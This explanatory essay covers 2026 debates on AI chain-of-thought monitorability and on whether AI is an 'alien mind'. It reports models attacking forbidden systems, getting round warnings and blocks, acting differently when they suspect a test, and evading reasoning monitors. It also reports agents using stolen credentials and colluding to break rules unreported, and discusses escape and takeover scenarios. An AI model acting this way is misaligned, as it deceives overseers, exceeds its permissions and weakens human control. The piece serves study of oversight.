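OpenAI attributes the change mainly to Astra's greater ability. Over several generations, its models have gained more control over their chain of thought as they have become better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that its training put no significant direct pressure on the reasoning. It is also quite confident that changes to the architecture didn't cause the increase in control, though it is still investigating.

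After The Information's report, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said that the depth of computation in the company's current models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Raschka points out that any extra depth could come from looping or just from more ordinary layers. He thinks it highly likely that Astra uses some form of looping, but doubts that looping did much to obscure its reasoning. In his view, a more capable model writes less because it makes fewer mistakes. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model than Sol, uses about 80% more tokens to perform similarly, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable because it writes less.

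This is a good explanation of why Astra writes less. It doesn't explain as well why Astra is much better at following rules about its reasoning, or why two of the tests showed a gap even when the reasoning was long.

Pachocki later described three factors that were making reasoning harder to monitor:

- Reasoning models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems and with the use of tools. Developers have to supervise many of those interactions, which blurs the boundary between the reasoning and the text that they train.
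- Models are getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and changing it.
- Better pretraining makes models more capable even when they write nothing.

The first factor makes OpenAI's assurance about direct pressure less comforting. Even if a developer never scores an agent's private reasoning, scoring the agent's messages to other agents may teach it habits that carry over to that reasoning. The 2025 position paper had warned of a similar effect from training on final answers.

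Mowshowitz accepts that greater ability explains much of the decline but thinks something else must have contributed. He would have expected Astra's general progress to give it a horizon of five to nine minutes without writing, not 30. He also notes that control fell during reinforcement learning in earlier models but rose in Astra. OpenAI may have accidentally put pressure on the reasoning, as Anthropic has done, or the training data may now include many descriptions of how companies monitor AI. His estimate of the horizon is a rough reading of a trend, but the reversal during reinforcement learning needs an explanation.

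He hopes that OpenAI is wrong about the cause. A company can correct a mistake in training, but if models become harder to read simply because they become more capable, the problem will get worse with each new generation.

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is more worried about what recurrent depth could lead to. He said that if OpenAI took the technique further, it could greatly increase the number of loops and destroy the value of reading the chain of thought. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked Pachocki for keeping the depth low, but feared that companies were in a race to the bottom and urged him to help set an industry standard. Both concerns hold even if recurrent depth did not cause Astra's drop, because competition could still push companies towards much deeper loops.

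The published evidence can't settle the dispute. The link between control and solving problems without written reasoning fits OpenAI's explanation, but it would also be expected if the architecture let the model do more computation between words. The clearest test would be to train two models that differed only in whether they looped, and compare their reasoning.

### Better behaviour, weaker evidence

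OpenAI's main reason for releasing Astra despite the decline is that the model behaves better than Sol. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls it the company's most aligned model. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test with very hard hacking tasks and put a second copy of the secret flag on a system the models had no permission to attack. At its highest reasoning setting and without safeguards, Sol made a substantial attack on that system in 55.4% of attempts. Astra never attacked it and solved 1.3% of the tasks honestly.

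Astra also did better than Sol on less dramatic tests. In simulated office work, Astra tried to get around a warning or a block 19% of the time, compared with 64% for Sol. When OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, a monitor flagged Astra for serious misconduct 34 times and Sol 73 times.

The last comparison relies on evidence that has become weaker, because OpenAI had the monitor identify misconduct from the model's chain of thought. If two models each misbehave 100 times, and the monitor catches 80 cases from the one that writes more and 40 from the other, the second will seem to misbehave half as often. The hacking test doesn't have this problem, because an attack on the forbidden system is visible in the model's actions.

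Astra might also have behaved well because it suspected a test. Its reasoning showed signs of such suspicion in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks where either model showed these signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but this check misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in about half of samples at the highest setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct in its tests were not substantial evidence either way.

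AISI tested Astra in simulations based on recent incidents in which AI agents had attacked real software projects. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra did so in two of 500. Astra often discussed the limits of its task and went beyond them anyway, though AISI couldn't tell whether it did so only because it had recognised the simulation.

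Astra's improvement is probably real, at least for the kinds of misconduct OpenAI tested most directly. But OpenAI can be less sure of it than if Astra were as readable as Sol. The company has extended its monitoring to everything Astra does with tools, internally and for customers, and wants to find methods that don't depend on the chain of thought.

### Later models and a proposal for disclosure

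The decline continued in November 2026 with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to system card passages quoted in Mowshowitz's review that month, the model showed more signs of knowing it was being tested, and on some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI reported that the model performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests.

Davies and Bearman compare the smaller changes that other companies have reported. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.1 had slightly more control over its reasoning than Claude Mythos Preview with the most effective prompt. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 4 Argon had no more control than Gemini 3.1 Pro after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. It described Argon as "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, but said that the reasoning remained legible and informative. The companies use different tests, so nobody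 can tell from these reports whose models are easiest to monitor.

In the November 2026 version of their paper, Davies and Bearman propose that every leading developer should publish the same five things, one for each of their conditions for monitoring:

- **Access:** qualified outsiders can read the model's raw chain of thought and check the relevant details of its architecture.
- **Legibility:** an average score on a standard scale.
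- **Faithfulness:** results from several kinds of test, taken before and after the later stages of training.
- **Detection:** the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitors.
- **Uplift:** how much better a monitor does with the chain of thought than with the actions alone.

If a monitor catches 70% of harmful behaviour from the actions alone and 85% when it can also read the reasoning, the uplift is 15 percentage points. The uplift can fall because the reasoning has become less informative or because the actions have become more informative. Both happened with Astra, so the uplift would need to be reported with the separate scores.

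Davies and Bearman chose these five from 21 candidates, partly by how easily companies could report them. They found that none of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind reports all five, but each has been reported by at least one of them. The largest gap is in faithfulness, where no company publishes a full set of tests.

Davies and Bearman would let only vetted groups, such as government bodies and accredited researchers, read the raw reasoning, because it sometimes contains dangerous information and competitors could train their own models on it. This seems practical, since METR has already received raw chains of thought from several developers in a pilot project.

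It is less clear that disclosure would stop the decline. Davies and Bearman hope that publishing bad results will damage a company's reputation enough to make it act. But OpenAI published Astra's results, drew a lot of criticism and released the model anyway. It has promised not to accept further losses of readability "beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that good behaviour carries over to new situations, but hasn't said what the limit is. Giving outside experts access to the architecture might achieve more, because they could check how many rounds of computation Astra does between words. At present they know this only from The Information's report and Pachocki's statement.

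## Autumn 2026: the public argument over whether AI is an alien mind

Three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its chief scientist, Pachocki, published *An Alien Mind* (2026), an essay on why developers can't take the values of such systems for granted. Like Yudkowsky and Soares, he describes AI as grown more than designed. Researchers can find small mechanisms inside it, much as neuroscientists do in a brain, but they can't fully describe how it works as a whole.

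Pachocki argues that people can't assume machine intelligence will follow human principles, because it comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence. Even if a machine has learned those principles, it may not extend them to new situations as a person would.

Pachocki distinguishes two kinds of alignment. Goal alignment is whether an AI tries to accomplish the goal it is given. Value alignment is whether it holds general principles and acts reasonably on them when its instructions are unclear or conflict, or the situation is unfamiliar. Suppose a shop asks an AI to find a cheaper supplier of children's car seats. Goal alignment is enough to make it search hard and compare prices. If the cheapest supplier has forged its crash-test certificates, and the instructions don't mention forgery, the AI needs value alignment to turn the offer down. Pachocki concedes that the boundary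 is blurry. In this case, an AI that really understood the request would know that the shop doesn't want dangerous seats.

Developers have two main ways to train for alignment, and Pachocki sees a weakness in each. The first rewards good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually by having another AI judge the model's actions against written principles. This can work very well in the average case, but it depends on how many situations the training covers and how well the model generalises from them. As an example, Pachocki cites the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents kept to one limit but broke others.

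The second method relies on what the model learned in pretraining. Developers add texts that encourage good behaviour, or steer the model towards a well-behaved character, as the persona selection model describes. If they then train it hard to achieve very difficult goals, it may keep producing decent-sounding thoughts but learn to twist them to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki thinks this probably happened in recent incidents involving another company's model, a description that fits Claude Mythos 5.

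OpenAI has no satisfactory theory of how a model's training will carry over to new situations. Pachocki therefore thinks being able to check a model's alignment is arguably more important than the methods for producing it. OpenAI mainly checks alignment by reading the model's chain of thought, but this is becoming less reliable. He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hopes companies will slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce.

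OpenAI is nevertheless directing its research towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, because Pachocki believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He adds that the field as a whole should not greatly accelerate such research. His strongest argument for continuing to train smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence against other AI. Any rival could give the same reasons for continuing, so his case for slowing down depends heavily on coordination.

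### Does a different origin mean different values?

Pachocki's premise supports a weaker conclusion than the word "alien" suggests, because having no reason to expect human values from an AI isn't a reason to expect different ones. People can trust a stranger to some extent because they know roughly how human beings work, including what usually makes them feel guilty or afraid. They don't have that reason to trust an AI, so developers need other evidence that it is safe.

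Different processes can produce similar results when there are few good ways to do a job. Octopuses and people separately evolved camera-like eyes because light behaves the same way for both. There are probably few good ways to predict human writing without human concepts, but the task constrains a model's motives much less, because a model can predict motives it doesn't have. A shared origin doesn't guarantee shared values either, since members of the same family often have different values.

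The incidents of summer 2026 therefore support Pachocki's worry more strongly than the origin of AI does, though the failings they exposed were recognisably human.

### Training as evolution

Robert Wright, whose latest book, *The God Test*, is about AI, thinks AI resembles human minds in fundamental ways. In a November 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he recalled that researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where AI got its name, expected to describe human thought precisely enough to build it into machines. They never managed this, but Wright believes today's models perform the core functions of the human mind.

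Wright's explanation is that training resembles evolution as well as learning. If a mutation strengthens certain connections in an animal's brain and the resulting behaviour helps it survive and reproduce, natural selection tends to preserve those connections. Training also changes the connections in a network, tests the result and keeps what works. The main difference is that the changes in training aren't random, because an algorithm calculates which ones are likely to help. Wright compares this to Lamarck's theory of evolution but still regards it as trial and error.

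In his view, training reverse-engineers some of the brain's inborn machinery from the language people produce with it. For example, a network starts with no information about what its symbols mean, and nobody supplies any. Once it predicts the symbols well, researchers can find representations of word meanings in its numbers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also compare training with evolution, but use the comparison to predict strange motives. Wright's version is stronger as an account of abilities, because a network that predicts human language has to reproduce much of what the brain does with language, though not necessarily in the same way. Mounk mentioned the linguist Gašper Beguš, who argues that language models are a strong counterexample to Noam Chomsky's theory that the brain has built-in structures for grammar. If Chomsky is right about people, models acquire grammar differently, but if he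 is wrong, people and models may be more alike than he would have expected.

Wright is nonetheless worried. He and Mounk discussed what the breakout by OpenAI's agents meant for the chances of an agreement between the United States and China to slow AI development. His theory gives no reason to relax, because evolution also gave people rivalry, loyalty to their own group and a talent for self-deception. These show up in what people write, so a process that recovers the brain's useful machinery from language could recover them too.

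### Pinker and Alexander on intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued about whether "more intelligent than people" is a meaningful description. Alexander had challenged Pinker to a public debate. Pinker declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), which set out his arguments, and Alexander replied with his own letter.

Pinker first objects that predictions of doom treat intelligence as a single quantity of power. They extrapolate from animals, through dull and clever people, to a machine that knows everything. Pinker thinks an intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that however clever it is, it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

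Alexander answers that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, and that GPT-9 will be more intelligent than GPT-6. He says that models will at some point surpass people, and that he is making no deeper philosophical claim. He reminds Pinker of similar doubts in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In the 2022 debate, critics pointed out that models couldn't count the trophies on a table after someone put down two and then one more. GPT-4 could, and an unreleased OpenAI model has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. In September, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Pinker had admitted underestimating how capable language models would become.

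Alexander also cites evidence that different abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have found similar patterns in rats and primates. In AI, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a single factor explains about 80% of the variation in models' scores on any given benchmark. If scores on a test typically differ from the average by 20 points, predictions based on a model's general ability would typically be off by about nine.

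This is good evidence that general ability is a useful measure, but it doesn't show that intelligence is a single thing inside a model. Larger models usually get more data and computing power, which could improve many separate skills at once. Similarly, richer countries tend to have more hospitals, better roads and faster internet, although no single mechanism produces all three. Pinker may therefore be right about the mechanisms but wrong to find them reassuring.

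Alexander makes a similar point with a joke paper from 2017, which argued that machines could never be larger than people because size has many dimensions. A snake is longer than a person but much thinner, so it's debatable which is bigger, but a cruise ship is clearly bigger than a person. Alexander accepts that today's models are better than people at some things and worse at others, but expects continued progress to raise even their weakest abilities above human level.

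Pachocki doesn't think the question matters much for safety. He agrees with Pinker that machine intelligence isn't directly comparable with human intelligence, but says an AI would be very dangerous if it surpassed people at enough things. The need for experiments would limit how fast it could learn, but people have the same limit and it hasn't protected chimpanzees from them.

### Does intelligence bring a wish for power?

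Pinker also objects that scenarios such as the paperclip maximiser, an AI that sacrifices humanity to make more paperclips, confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. In 2022 he had already mocked the idea that an intelligent tool would develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". A commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* replied that Pinker hadn't understood the other side's argument.

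That criticism is fair. Bostrom's argument requires only that power be useful for the machine's goal, not that the machine want to rule. Stolen credentials were useful to OpenAI's agents in the same way, because they helped the agents pass a test.

Pinker has a better case against another assumption in the paperclip story, that the AI pursues a single goal without restraint. A system with many goals, some of which it can satisfy completely, has less reason to keep acquiring resources. But developers reward persistence, as OpenAI did with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. Persistence makes an agent more useful on long tasks, but also harder to stop when it goes wrong.

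The two sides are closer on policy than their letters might suggest. According to IT之家, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Pachocki's proposed safety standards would require much the same. Alexander also wants an international agreement to slow AI, and puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 20%. Pinker thinks predictions of doom don't help people deal with the real dangers. In November, he returned to the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*.

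### Would AI stay human-like as it improves itself?

Even if Wright is right that today's models are human-like, models may not stay that way once AI systems design their successors. Craig Kaplan, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, and Liron Shapira, who hosts the podcast *Doom Debates*, discussed this question in a debate. Kaplan puts the chance of catastrophe at 10%, but he believes that intelligent entities become more thoughtful as they get smarter. When Shapira raised the idea of a killing machine much smarter than people, Kaplan answered that it would be smart enough to see that killing everybody isn't a good purpose, just as people don't destroy every flower because they can.

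The comparison with flowers does not address the usual worry, which is that people would die as a side effect, just as flowers die when builders who have nothing against them pave a meadow. Kaplan would also have to show that reflection leads very different minds to similar values.

Kaplan believes that the same principles of cognitive science govern people and advanced AI. He did his doctoral research with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who compared a person to an ant crossing a beach. The ant's path winds mostly because the beach is uneven. If AI seems human largely because its surroundings are human, it could become less like people as more of its training text comes from other AI systems and more of its work is with them.

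How far AI drifts from human-like thinking may depend more on the number of generations than on the number of years. If each generation of AI kept 95% of what was human-like in the one before, slightly less than half would be left after 14 generations. That would take 14 years at one generation a year, but just over a year if AI systems produced a new generation every month. Nobody knows the real rate of loss, and it could differ for concepts, motives and reasoning.

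Of an AI's human traits, its motives might last longest. An AI that cares about people would have a reason to build successors that care about them too, just as Bostrom expects a machine to protect its final goals, though it would still have to solve the alignment problem that its own makers faced. It would have much less reason to preserve human ways of reasoning if it found faster ones. Self-improvement could therefore make an AI's reasoning unreadable to people well before it changed what the AI wants, and people would have little means of telling whether its motives had survived.

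Kaplan hopes to manage the danger with networks of AI systems that check one another's work faster than people can. He aims to reduce the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 0.01%, though he admits that the surveys behind his estimates are "bad data". In theory, three checkers that each miss a tenth of dangerous plans would together miss only one in a thousand, which matches the thousandfold reduction he wants. But this works only if the checkers' mistakes are unrelated. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, mostly copies of one model, helped one another break the rules and didn't report it.

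He and Shapira also disagreed about whether peaceful "stoner" AIs could survive beside a "Caesar" AI that wants to conquer the universe. Suppose 100 AIs start with equal resources, and 99 are content with what they have while one doubles its resources every year. After three years it has eight times what it started with, and the others together could still easily stop it. After seven years it has 128 times as much, more than the other 99 combined. The peaceful majority can protect itself, and perhaps people too, but only if it notices early and is willing to fight.

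### Kind rulers and resilient subjects

In October 2026, the sociologist James Hughes argued in "Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans" that an AI could leave people without power even if it stayed kind. The philosopher Nicholas Agar had argued that ordinary people would be unlikely to coexist with posthumans, people with radically enhanced abilities. Hughes is concerned about AI instead, and argues that even kind rule by minds that people can't understand would be a loss of autonomy.

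An AI could govern a country well, telling each town which of its industries to close and making the towns that obey richer. But if no one can follow the AI's reasons, citizens can obey or refuse, but can't argue with it, suggest something better or notice when it has made a mistake.

People already rely on surgeons and engineers whose work they don't understand. They keep some control because other experts can check that work and patients can go to a different surgeon. Hughes's objection is therefore strongest when nobody can check the AI or replace it. In that case people have lost the ability to decide their collective future, even though the AI has done nothing they would reject.

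The philosopher Seth Lazar had been a fairly prominent sceptic of the risks of losing control of AI and of extinction. He now thinks that loss of control is becoming more likely, but still doubts that it will lead to extinction. Shortly before Pachocki's essay appeared, he wrote publicly that the evidence since GPT-4 had repeatedly shown people like him to be wrong and people like the AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra to be right.

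Lazar says his remaining doubt rests mostly on a conviction that humanity is resilient, not on a technical forecast. He considers the disagreement marginal, since a catastrophe that people survived would also be awful. Resilience is a better reason to expect survival than to expect people to regain control. People have recovered from plagues and famines, but a capable AI, unlike either, might anticipate a recovery and act to prevent it.
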